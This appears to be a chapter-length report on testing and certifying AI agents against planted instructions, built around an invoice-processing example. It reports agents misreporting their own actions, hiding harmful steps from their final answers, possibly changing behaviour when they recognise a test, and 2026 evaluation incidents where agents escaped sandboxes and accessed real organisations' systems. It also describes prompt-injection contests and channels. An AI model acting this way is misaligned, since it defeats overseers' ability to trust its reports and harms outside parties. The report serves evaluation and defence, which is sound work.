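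Some researchers use real services instead. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) gave agents real email and chat accounts opened for the test, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They argue that a simulated mail service can record an attempt to send a message but may miss details such as whether the message arrives. For Pellow's agent, a simulated bank is probably good enough, because the test mainly needs to show which payments the agent drafts.

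The tasks should include both ordinary and hostile invoices. Suppose the tester writes 300 ordinary invoices, including duplicates and one from a supplier that really has changed its bank, and 60 that contain planted instructions. The ordinary invoices show what mistakes the agent makes without an attacker. They also show whether it passes the hostile ones only because it refuses to process anything.

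Each hostile invoice needs an otherwise identical copy without the planted text. Zhao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the planted text affected what the agent did and the attacker's goal was achieved. Pellow's tester can apply the same rule by comparing the agent's behavior on the two invoices. If the agent misreads the account number on both, it has made an ordinary mistake.

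Before the first run, the tester writes down what counts as a violation. For this agent, that could be a draft to an account that isn't on the supplier list, a draft above £2,000, or any attempt to send email or release money. An attempt that the bank or mail provider blocks is still evidence of how the agent behaves, but it doesn't harm the customer, so the tester counts it separately. Some cases are debatable, such as a draft payment to a new account with a warning for the employee who approves it. The tester could reasonably count this either way, but has to decide before seeing the results.

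A language model can respond differently to the same input, so the tester runs each hostile invoice five times. It then grades the runs from the bank's and the mail provider's logs, because an agent's own account of its work can be wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reported deleting a secret although its owner could still see the email in the mailbox. Attackers can also make an agent hide what it did. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports thousands of successful attacks in a contest run by the security company Gray Swan AI, where an attack generally counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

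The published result could look like this, with invented figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tested | Invoice Agent 2.3, with its hash; Model M, release of 3 August 2026; default permissions |
| Environment | Simulated mailbox, supplier list and bank |
| Ordinary tasks | 300 invoices, one run each: no violations |
| Hostile tasks | 60 planted texts, five runs each: 9 wrong drafts in 300 runs, all from 2 of the texts |
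| Blocked attempts | 4 attempts to send email |
| Grading | Bank and mail logs; a person also read 50 runs |
| Not tested | Tools added by customers; attackers who write several messages |
| Test set and date | Private set, version 7; 5 October 2026; first attempt |

Evaluators of AI models have begun to publish similar details. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, several organisations have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that includes a list of questions about the conditions of an evaluation. In one such disclosure, the nonprofit SecureBio said it had four business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, although according to AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio also narrowed the assessment to fit the time, which a reader would not know from its results alone.

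### What a clean result proves

Pellow's agent handled 300 ordinary invoices without a violation, but its failure rate may still be above zero. If the agent fails on a share $p$ of such invoices and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ clean runs is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

An agent with a failure rate above this bound would produce a clean result less than one time in 20. The last column of the table applies each bound to a customer with 10,000 tasks a month.

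| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 2,600 |
| 100 | 3% | 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 6 |

Even 5,000 clean runs therefore can't rule out six failures a month. At five minutes each, those runs take more than 400 hours of agent time. A tester can run many copies at once, but must pay for the model on every run and repeat the tests for each new version.

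A certifier can use the same method to set a pass rule that allows some failures. To keep the upper bound at 3%, it needs 100 runs with no failures, about 160 with one, or about 210 with two. In Pellow's earlier record, version 2.2 resisted 46 of 50 planted instructions, so attacks succeeded in 8% of runs and the upper bound is about 17%.

These calculations apply only if the developer takes the test once. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure. If its developer can take the test five times and publish the best result, that chance rises to 90%. Readers could see the extra attempts in the log of repeat attempts suggested earlier.

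Repeated runs of one invoice are also less informative than the same number of runs on different invoices. Five runs on one planted text show how reliably that text works, but very little about other texts. If all 300 hostile runs had been clean, the tester would still have tried only 60 texts, so the upper bound on the share of such texts that work would be about 5%, rather than the 1% that 300 different texts would give.

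### When an attacker chooses the input

The bound holds only if future inputs resemble the tested ones. That is a reasonable assumption for ordinary invoices, as long as the tester chose a realistic mix. It fails for a fraudster, who decides what to send and can try again after a failure. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is

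$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

Sending 100 invoices costs a fraudster almost nothing.

Attempts are not really independent, which can increase the risk. In Pellow's invented result, attacks succeeded in 3% of hostile runs, but one of the two successful texts worked all five times. A fraudster who found that text would have no reason to use the other 59 and could send it to every company that uses the agent.

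Similarly, in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, Claude and GPT models had some of the lowest overall rates of successful attack. Yet when the researchers repeated attacks that had already succeeded against one of these models, at least half worked on that model again. The low average mostly reflects how hard it is to find a successful attack, and an attack may be fairly reliable once someone has found it.

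Two large contests give an idea of what persistent attackers can do. In one, held in March and April 2025, nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping and healthcare. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts, more than 62,000 of which made an agent break its rules. Attackers succeeded in 5.7% of sessions when they wrote to the agent directly, and in 27.1% when they planted instructions in material it read, which is also how an attack by fraudulent invoice works.

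Zou and colleagues then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models. With one attack per scenario, the models broke the rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model. With ten, most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These attacks had all worked before, so the rates apply to an attacker who already has a good collection, not to a beginner.

The later contest, described by Dziemian and colleagues, covered only planted instructions. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so there was no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. The calculation with a constant 1% chance is therefore a fair approximation for a crowd of attackers, though these attackers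 spread their attempts over many scenarios. Against Claude Opus 4.5, they succeeded in only 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final results.

The participants had some advantages over a real fraudster. They could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for single-message attacks. But a fraudster could buy a copy of Pellow's agent and practise on it, which would make up for much of the difference.

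The two contests counted successes differently, so the lower success rates in the second don't show that agents became safer. Zou and colleagues' overall rate for the first contest is 12.7% of user sessions, but about 3.4% of individual attempts succeeded. In the second contest, successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of those that participants submitted for judging, which they could do after seeing the agent's response.

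The requirement to hide the attack lowered the later figures further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these counted toward its headline rate, because in the rest its answer failed the judges' other criteria. A defrauded company loses the money whether or not the agent mentions the payment afterwards, so it will care about the 16%.

### Attacks through other channels and over several messages

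A planted instruction that fails in an email may work elsewhere. Zhao and colleagues ran 169 attacks against agents on the OpenClaw harness with each of five models. The table gives the percentage that succeeded for three of the models.

| How the attack arrived | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chat (15 attacks) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Email (50) | 2 | 20 | 12 |
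| Local document (50) | 0 | 34 | 30 |
| Code repository (4) | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Web tutorial (50) | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| All attacks (169) | 10.7 | 27.2 | 29.6 |

All five models failed every group-chat attack. Zhao and colleagues trace this at least partly to OpenClaw, which passed messages from other members of a group to the model with the same label as messages from the user. Of the 18 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, 15 came through group chat. The model's overall attack success rate of 10.7% therefore greatly overstates the risk for a company whose agent reads only email and greatly understates it for one whose staff instruct the agent in a shared channel. A record should give a separate result for each channel. These results are also rough, because Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs and tried only four attacks through code repositories.

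Most of these tests consist of one hostile text and one response. Shapira and colleagues tested agents under conditions closer to ordinary use. For two weeks, 20 researchers interacted with six agents that had live email and chat accounts, memory that lasted between conversations, and unrestricted command-line access. The researchers documented at least ten significant security breaches.

Several of the failures took more than one message. One agent refused to reveal a social security number on request, but when the same person asked for the whole email, it sent it with the number included. Another gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner, after he complained that his own messages had gone missing, accused the agent of a breach of privacy and said that time was running out. Pellow's tester could base a useful test on this, in which a supplier sends five increasingly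 urgent emails about an unpaid invoice.

*Agents of Chaos* is more useful as a source of test cases than as a guide to failure rates. It does not estimate how often such failures occur. The agents had wider access than a sensible company would allow, the software was at an early stage, and some attacks failed, including one in which an agent refused to help forge an email.

### Publishing a score with its scope

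A registry also needs a format for results. *SwarmScore-Canary* (Stone, 2026), the SwarmScore V2 draft mentioned earlier, proposes one for marketplaces where agents do paid work. It is one person's submission, not a standard, and it expires in March 2027 unless someone renews or replaces it.

Under Stone's proposal, the marketplace sends each agent harmful requests in separate test sessions and publishes a score out of 100. The score must come with the version of the test library, its cut-off date and a disclaimer about what it covers. After a major update to the agent's model, the score is provisional for 30 days. Developers have seven days to appeal against a verdict, and a person reviews the appeal. The marketplace adds up the activity of all of a developer's agents, so a developer can't avoid the tests by dividing its work among them. These rules are sensible, and a registry for other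 kinds of agents could adopt most of them.

The score is less convincing. An agent needs only ten tests to get one, and passing all ten gives an upper bound of 26% on its failure rate. In Stone's sample record, the disclaimer mentions 52 known attacks, but the agent has taken only 18 tests in the past 90 days. A weighted average can also hide a serious failure. Under Stone's formula, an agent that passes 17 high-severity tests but hands over login details in one critical test scores 91.

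Stone's worked example also contains an error. It divides the agent's 9.0 points by the number of tests, 12, to get a score of 75. The formula divides by the sum of the tests' weights, 10.1, so the score should be 89. Publishing the number of violations, as in Pellow's entry, would avoid both this kind of mistake and the problem with averages.

The grading is also weak because it decides most verdicts by matching keyword patterns in the agent's response. Cartagena and Teixeira found that a model can refuse in text after attempting the forbidden action. Agents with too few tests get an estimated score of up to 70, based on how reliably they complete tasks and honour payments. The marketplace must label this score as inferred, but an untested agent can still display a higher number than a tested one.

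### Why good results can mislead

Developers can prepare for a test they have seen. Zhao and colleagues demonstrate this with a defence they built against their own attacks. It screens what the agent reads and checks each action against a set of rules before allowing it. Seven of the rules protect resources in the test environment, such as the wallet. With the defence in place, none of the attacks on GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded, and the defence interrupted only nine of 899 actions in ordinary tasks. The researchers warn that this is not evidence of general protection. But a developer who did the same could publish only the 0% attack success rate, which would make its safety record look stronger than the evidence supports.

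The usual remedy is to keep some of the tests private and replace them regularly. Zou and colleagues planned a private leaderboard, and Stone would add 10 to 15 new test requests a month and retire those used most. But private tests make a public record harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat a test they haven't seen. A registry could publish each set of tests after retiring it, so that anyone can check whether the tests were reasonable. It could also keep a few private tests unchanged in each new set, to tell whether scores have risen because the agents improved or because the new tests are easier.

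A customer's configuration may also differ from the tested one, and even a small setting can affect how well the agent resists attacks. In Dziemian and colleagues' repeated attacks, 35% succeeded against the model Kimi K2, compared with 30% when it reasoned before answering. A tester can't try every combination of settings but can test the defaults and the riskiest ones the developer supports. If the registry publishes the tested settings in a form software can read, the agent could warn customers whose settings fall outside the tested range.

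After a developer changes the model, an old test result can overstate or understate how vulnerable the agent is. The same attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% against Gemini 3 Pro. *INFUSE* (2026), another test of planted instructions, reported success rates of 26.3% for GPT-5, 12.6% for the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The smallest model's rate may be low partly because the model is less capable. Wu and colleagues' scoring avoids this problem.

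The short test suggested earlier for edits to an agent's instructions will catch only large differences. If an edit raises the failure rate to 3%, a test of 50 runs still has a 22% chance of finding no failures. The registry should show the short test's result separately, with its own number of runs, instead of using it to renew the old result.

Graders make mistakes as well. On average, a language model judged that 19.6% of the attacks in *INFUSE* had succeeded, compared with 15.4% under fixed checks. If a registry set its pass mark between the two, the same agent could pass or fail depending on the grader. Missed violations also raise the upper bound on an agent's violation rate. If a grader misses a fifth of them, the bound after 300 runs without a recorded violation is about 1.2% instead of 1%.

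For an invoice agent, a tester can grade most cases from the bank's log without a language model. If the tester does need a model, it should also have people grade a random sample of the runs and publish how often they disagreed with the model. The grading model should not come from the same family as the agent's, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge as a possible source of bias in their own grading. Developers also need a way to appeal. In the 2025 contest, automated systems made the first decision, and experts from government AI institutes could review disputed ones.

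Some models can recognise a test, and evaluators told NPR that they worry about models changing their behaviour to pass.

Even an honest result from a well-designed test may not predict what happens in use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results reveal much about behavior outside the test's settings. A registry can check whether its tests are predictive by comparing results with later incidents. Stone proposes to do this after 90 days and to review the whole test library if the scores explain less than 30% of the variation in incidents. Ninety days may be too short to observe serious failures, which should be rare. The error reports in Pellow's record would provide some of the incident data, but customers can report only the failures they notice.

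### Tests that reached real organisations

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each disclosed that agents under evaluation had acted on real outside systems. The details come from AISI's *Incident Report* and from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which also summarises OpenAI's disclosure.

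| Developer or tester | Dates in 2026 | Scale | Effect outside the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosed 21 July | Several models | Access to systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models |
| Anthropic | Earliest incident in April; disclosed 30 July | 6 of 141,006 runs reviewed | Unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 10 of 122 runs | 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations; no evidence of resulting harm |

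A reader would have learned little about these tests from the word "sandbox". OpenAI's models broke out of an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Anthropic believed its models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left a connection open. AISI deliberately allowed internet access. A test record should therefore state which outside connections the agent had and how the tester checked them.

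The testers also took very different amounts of time to notice. AISI's security team spotted unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and stopped the evaluation within about an hour. Anthropic found its incidents only when it reviewed old runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Nolan (2026) reports in Fortune that OpenAI's disclosure came just over a week before Anthropic's. Two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

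Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first signs. It now says that companies that supply test environments need the same monitoring and protection as its own systems. AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a test, and its evaluators will have to justify any internet access. AISI will also check that agents can complete each task by the intended route, because a faulty prompt had led some agents to treat a task as impossible within the rules.

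A laboratory that tests agents for a public registry should be accredited for containing them as well as for grading results, because it may be good at grading and still be unable to contain a capable agent. At a minimum, the laboratory should block outside connections by default, watch the runs as they happen, have someone on hand who can stop them, and have a plan for notifying anyone the agent affects. Small testing services may find this difficult, particularly if they test agents that can run code.

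The requirements can be lighter for agents with less access. In the 2026 incidents, the testers had asked capable models to break into simulated systems and had switched off some of the usual safeguards. Pellow's test would do neither, and the agent being tested has no web browser or command line. The test needs only one outside connection, to the company that hosts Model M, and the tester can block all others.

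## AIUC-1 and the other certificates sold to agent vendors

Vendors can already buy a certificate that includes outside testing of their agents. AIUC-1 is a standard for agents written by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for agents. The start-up launched in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, according to Fortune (2025). *AIUC-1 Explained*, a page by the AI security testing company Mindgard, calls AIUC-1 the only published standard designed for agents that includes both independent certification and simulated attacks. AIUC-1 is therefore the nearest commercial equivalent to the tested tier of a public record, although vendors publish little of the evidence behind their certificates.

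### What the standard requires

AIUC-1's requirements fall into six domains. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so the number of requirements can change. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard* lists 49 items in the January 2026 version. The release of 15 July 2026 has 51 active requirements. AIUC attached that release to its *Response to Consultation*, a submission to the Financial Stability Board, the international body that monitors risks to the financial system.

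| Domain | Requirements, July 2026 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Limit the data an agent can reach, according to its task and user |
| Security | 10 | Test the agent's resistance to attacks such as prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful or out-of-scope outputs |
| Reliability | 4 | Stop tool calls that carry out unauthorised actions |
| Accountability | 15 | Keep logs of what the agent does |
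| Society | 2 | Implement or document guardrails against use in cyberattacks |

Each requirement consists of more specific measures called controls. Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, counts 130 controls in a version with 51 requirements. Half of the controls are optional, and some apply only to agents with certain abilities, such as speaking or writing code. Limebear works for ElevenLabs, a voice AI company that holds the certificate.

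The optional half covers much of what a buyer of Pellow's invoice agent would want to know. To restrict tool calls, Pellow would have to limit the agent to approved tools, cap its transactions and log its calls, but human approval of sensitive actions is optional. The entire requirement to let users pause or stop the agent is also optional, as is the one on system documentation such as model cards. Vendors don't have to publish an agent card listing tools and permissions, so a certified agent can have no public claims about what it can access.

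Under one AIUC-1 requirement, vendors should limit what they publish about system configurations and performance metrics, because attackers could use the information. Pellow's public record raised the same worry, since fraudsters could learn from it that the agent drafts payments. AIUC-1 largely favours secrecy, which suits a certificate that a vendor shows to buyers in private but not a record that anyone can check.

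Six of the requirements call for tests at least every three months. They cover resistance to attack, harmful outputs, out-of-scope outputs, other risks specific to the agent, hallucinations and tool calls. The tool-call test is the most relevant to Pellow, because the tester tries to make the agent act without authority or reach restricted data. The controls specify how often to test, require qualified testers and make the vendor document the results and its repairs, but they set no maximum failure rate. AIUC may apply a limit in practice, but a buyer cannot learn from the requirements how often a certified agent may fail.

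### From scoping to certificate

*What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process from the auditor's side. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm that AIUC approved to audit against the standard.

1. The vendor and the assessors agree which agents to cover. A vendor with several usually starts with the riskiest.
2. AIUC compares the vendor's policies, technical documents and safeguards with the standard to find gaps.
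3. The vendor closes the gaps, with AIUC's help.
4. AIUC attacks the production system, looking for weaknesses such as hallucinations, data leaks and unsafe tool calls.
5. An outside auditor examines the evidence and decides whether the vendor conforms. AIUC then reviews the material and issues the certificate.

Sigman and Limebear both say the whole process takes four to eight weeks, but the amount of work varies far more. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani said that AIUC's largest customer needed only a few hours of staff time, mostly to collect evidence. He said the smallest had two or three employees when they began working together, and AIUC had to help it build the required safeguards.

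The vendor pays a yearly fee. Dattani's co-founder, Rune Kvist, broadly agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that it ranges from five figures to six. Even the low end is about 200 times the $49 that ibuildbots charges for its signed badge. AIUC-1 involves much more work than the badge, but few of the small developers a public registry would need to cover could afford it.

The certificate lasts 12 months. AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter, and the auditor repeats the full audit every year. This schedule suits agents better than the one for Singapore's device labels, which can last three years, but an agent can still change a good deal between tests. Under the July 2026 requirements, the vendor documents which changes need a formal review and tests them itself before release. If Pellow rewrote the agent's instructions two weeks after a quarterly test, about 11 weeks could pass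 before AIUC tested the new version.

AIUC recommends a stricter approach in its submission to the Financial Stability Board. It lists changes that should lead a bank to reassess an agent, including a new model, prompt, tool or permission, and says the bank can usually limit the reassessment to the affected parts. It also suggests that records show the tested configuration, the date and scope of the tests, any open findings, and whether the agent's approval is current, conditional or suspended. A public registry could adopt both lists almost unchanged.

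Mindgard says that AIUC has published no procedure or grace period for repairs after a failed quarterly test. A buyer who sees a valid certificate therefore can't tell whether the agent passed its latest test or failed it and is under repair.

### Two certified vendors

ElevenLabs and UiPath, which sells software for automating business processes, have announced AIUC-1 certificates. The table compares the information disclosed in UiPath's *AIUC-1 certification* and Limebear's article.

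| | UiPath | ElevenLabs |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | IXP (which extracts data from documents), Agents and Autopilot | Voice agents on the ElevenAgents platform |
| Reported tests | More than 2,000 | 5,835, in 14 risk categories |
| Named auditor | Schellman | None |
| Versions, tools and permissions tested | Not given | Not given |
| Failure rates | Not given | Not given |

ElevenLabs' agents went through almost three times as many tests as UiPath's products, but that doesn't show they are safer. The number of tests is only the denominator of a failure rate, and the announcements don't give the number of failures. UiPath's products could have failed 1% of their 2,000 tests (20 failures) and ElevenLabs' agents 5% of theirs (about 290), but the announcements are equally compatible with ElevenLabs having the lower rate. If the number of failures were known, the larger test set would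 give a tighter bound on the failure rate.

The totals also combine different risks and products. ElevenLabs' tests average about 417 per category, but Limebear doesn't say how many concerned data leaks, for example. UiPath's tests average about 670 for each of its three products if AIUC divided them evenly, which it may not have. Mindgard adds that AIUC's library of more than 5,000 scenarios contains many variations on the same kinds of attack. Like the repeated runs of Pellow's invoices, these variations are less informative than the same number of different attacks would be.

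AIUC tests in several rounds, so an agent may withstand an attack because the vendor repaired that weakness after an earlier round. The repair is worthwhile, but passing afterwards is weaker evidence that the agent can withstand new attacks. The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, raised this problem with the founders, citing a study in which human attackers got past every defence they tried. Kvist replied that there was no neat answer to when a tester should stop, and that it depends, as in cybersecurity, on how much assurance buyers want and will pay for. That is realistic, but it means the amount of testing depends partly on the customer's budget.

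According to Limebear, the tests do produce the missing figures, as pass and fail rates for each category of risk, and vendors receive a full report. UiPath directs customers to an online trust centre for its compliance documents. A large customer can probably get the report by asking. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser advises buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly test as well, and to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. Consumers and small companies are less likely to get any of this.

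A public register doesn't supply the missing details either. Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Alpharun* (2025) shows an AIUC-1 entry for a company that sells AI coaching for sales staff. The entry names version 1.0 of the standard, describes AIUC-1 in general terms and gives the date 21 July 2025. It doesn't identify the agent version or report any test results. It also gives no expiry date, although an AIUC-1 certificate lasts only a year.

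A vendor's certificate also doesn't cover the agents its customers build. ElevenLabs says companies using its platform start with up to 75% of the requirements already met. The Italian property site Immobiliare.it, one of its customers, obtained a certificate for its own voice agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work to configure the tests. The platform can plausibly meet requirements for shared features such as encryption and logging, but the customer writes the agent's instructions and connects its tools, so the remaining requirements could include much of what determines how the agent behaves.

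### Who chooses the scope and the assessor

Zeltser, a security executive who has long written about compliance certificates, treats an AIUC-1 report as useful evidence that someone tested the agent's controls, and his criticisms are about who makes the decisions.

According to Zeltser, AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor first decides which product counts as one and which tools and data flows to certify. Pellow could submit the part of its software that reads invoices and leave out the part that drafts payments. The certificate would be accurate, but a buyer who saw only the badge would assume that it covered payments. Once the vendor has chosen a system, AIUC has a method for working out which requirements apply. AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board also proposes a definition of an "agentic system" that includes prompts, tools, permissions and any other agents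 involved. If AIUC required every certificate to cover a whole system as defined there, vendors could no longer leave out the risky parts.

The vendor also chooses and pays the auditor. Zeltser points out that audit firms compete for repeat business, and that promises of "fast and easy" audits have already damaged the credibility of SOC 2, an older certificate for data security. Competition for AIUC-1 audits may grow, since BSI, the UK's national standards body and a large commercial certifier, now offers the certificate too (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). Studies of other industries have measured how auditors behave when paid by the companies they audit, and the results give reason for concern.

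Schellman is "accredited", but by AIUC itself, not by an outside accreditation body. Zeltser concludes that the standard rests on AIUC's own authority.

The most serious concern is that AIUC writes the standard, helps vendors meet it, runs the tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. For example, if AIUC advises Pellow to add a filter against planted instructions and then tests the filter, a failure reflects badly on AIUC's advice. Two certified vendors, UiPath and ElevenLabs, are also official technical contributors to the standard. They know which safeguards work in practice, but they also benefit from requirements they already meet.

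AIUC acknowledges to the Financial Stability Board that it has a commercial interest in third-party assurance, and says that certificates should never replace a bank's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". The outside audit is a partial safeguard because a second firm examines the vendor's policies and technical evidence. But AIUC tests the agent's behaviour itself, and no outside body checks how well it does so.

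### Does insurance give AIUC a reason to be strict?

Zeltser compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies, whose customers paid for their own ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Labenz, who has invested in AIUC, raised the same comparison with the founders. Kvist replied that a rating agency such as Moody's lost nothing directly when its ratings proved wrong, whereas insurance gives AIUC "skin in the game". If AIUC certifies a dangerous agent and the agent causes a large insured loss, AIUC loses money.

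Dattani said that AIUC would become a managing general agent, a company that designs and prices policies on behalf of insurers. The insurers pay the claims, since AIUC has no balance sheet of its own to pay them from, and share their profits with AIUC. At its launch, AIUC said its policies covered losses of up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. The insurers would bear a loss of that size, and AIUC would receive little or no commission.

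The risk of losing commission alone gives AIUC only a weak reason to turn a vendor away. Suppose a vendor it has doubts about would pay $100,000 a year for certification, and insuring that vendor would earn AIUC another $50,000 in commission if there were no large claim. These figures are invented, though the fee is within the range Kvist confirmed. AIUC would keep the $100,000 even if a claim wiped out the commission, whereas it would earn nothing by refusing the vendor.

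Kvist's other argument is stronger. He said that after large losses insurers would stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business. Let $p$ be the chance of a claim serious enough to end the partnership and $L$ the value of the future business AIUC would lose. Its expected gain from accepting the vendor is

$$\$150{,}000-p\,(\$50{,}000+L).$$

If $p$ is 5%, AIUC should refuse the vendor when $L$ is more than about $2.95 million. A start-up built around insurance could easily value its relationship with insurers at more than that. But if $p$ is 0.5%, the threshold rises to almost $30 million. AIUC therefore has a stronger incentive to refuse agents that are likely to cause a large loss soon than those with a small chance of causing a very large one.

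It works only for agents that are insured, and a vendor can buy certification without insurance. Kvist said that many customers buy both, but AIUC has no insurance money at stake when it certifies a vendor that doesn't buy a policy. Some harms may also fall outside the cover. The first policy, for ElevenLabs, covers financial loss caused by hallucinations and data leaks, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). If a fraudster's planted instruction led Pellow's agent to draft a payment to the wrong account, that might count as neither a hallucination nor a data leak, so a customer would need to read the policy's exact wording.

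The insurers have much more to lose than AIUC, which gives them a reason to check its work. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* makes a related case for compulsory liability insurance, because it would put insurers' own capital behind the assessment of risk. AIUC's model has part of this advantage, since insurers stand behind the policies. Buyers would be more reassured if they knew which insurers these were and how closely they examined the tests. At its launch, AIUC described them only as "the world's most trusted insurers". Mindgard says Beazley, a specialist insurer, has been named as a partner, but cites no announcement.

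Armilla AI, a competitor that also arranges policies for other insurers, offers up to $25 million of cover and names Chaucer, Axis Capital and Convex as its backers. Its *Protecting AI Pioneers* says that each policy includes an independent certification of the AI system, though Armilla has an interest in selling the policies.

Insurance claims would be the best evidence on whether AIUC's tests identify risky agents, but there has been little time for any to accumulate. TBPN Digest reported the first policy in February 2026, about eight months ago. Dattani recalled that when insurers began to face claims over computer failures and data leaks in the 2000s, courts took years to decide what policies covered.

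Kvist's favourite precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers funded around 1900 to set safety standards for electrical products. Those insurers already had data on what was going wrong. AIUC has a database of reported AI incidents but few insurance losses to learn from, so it offers insurers the results of its simulated attacks for setting prices. Nobody yet knows how well those results predict claims. In a few years, AIUC could help answer this by publishing the claim rates of agents that scored well and badly on its tests.

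### What the other certificates examine

Agent vendors often hold several certificates, but these don't all confirm the same thing, and most concern the company rather than the agent. The table shows how much each would help someone decide whether to trust Pellow's agent with invoices.

| Certificate or assessment | What it examines | What it could show about Pellow |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | Safeguards and behaviour of chosen agents | The agent went through simulated attacks |
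| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Pellow has a process for finding and handling AI risks |
| SOC 2 | An organisation's controls, such as those for data security | Pellow controls access to customers' invoices |
| STAR for AI | A company's security practices for AI services | Pellow answered a questionnaire, or an assessor reviewed its practices |
| BSI's performance assessment for language models | An adapted model's quality, safety and fitness for purpose | The model performs well enough on the chosen criteria |

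ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures through which an organisation manages its use of AI. The Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process* explains that the organisation first assesses the risks of its AI and the possible effects on people and society, then uses the results to choose which of the standard's controls to adopt. The certificate lasts three years, with a check every year.

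An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor might ask Pellow who approves a change of model and whether anyone reviewed the last incident, but would not test the agent by planting a false bank account in an invoice. Pellow could therefore have excellent procedures and an agent that is easy to deceive, although good procedures should help it discover the problem. One advantage of ISO/IEC 42001 is that outside accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. Zeltser recommends that buyers look for both certificates, one for the agent and one for the organisation around it.

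SOC 2 is also about the organisation. It comes from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and an auditor reports on a company's controls, either on one date or over a past period. For an invoice agent, the report is valuable evidence about whether Pellow's staff and systems keep customer data secure, which AIUC-1 covers less fully. Limebear says that AIUC-1 deliberately avoids repeating this work. A SOC 2 report doesn't cover what the agent does with an invoice after opening it.

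The Cloud Security Alliance's STAR for AI is the most similar to a two-tier public record, with its self-assessed and independently assessed levels. Buyers can look up a company's level in the public register, but neither level is a sandbox test of an agent.

BSI sells assessments that come closer to testing the product itself. One checks a vendor's claims about an AI system's performance, bias and robustness. Another tests a language model that a company has adapted for its own use, against measurable criteria for quality, safety and fitness for purpose. The second could show Pellow whether Model M reads invoices accurately, but the result would apply only to the model, not to the whole agent.

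An assessor can also examine a vendor's claims one at a time, as in the UK assessment of an agent gateway made by FIOR. A gateway is software that an agent's requests pass through to reach other systems. The FIOR report is public, so readers don't have to rely on a badge or ask the vendor for the evidence. This format would suit Pellow's record. An assessor could confirm "cannot send email" from the mail permissions, mark "deletes its copy after 30 days" as unproven, and leave the buyer to decide whether the second claim matters.

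## Trust seals, energy labels and paid auditors

Vendors choose and pay the auditors who certify their agents, and nobody has published evidence on how reliable the certificates are. There is better evidence about some older seals, labels and audits. A researcher compared websites that had a privacy seal with websites that didn't, US government investigators applied for an energy label for made-up products, and a team of economists ran a randomised trial of pollution auditors in India.

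### A privacy seal that attracted worse websites

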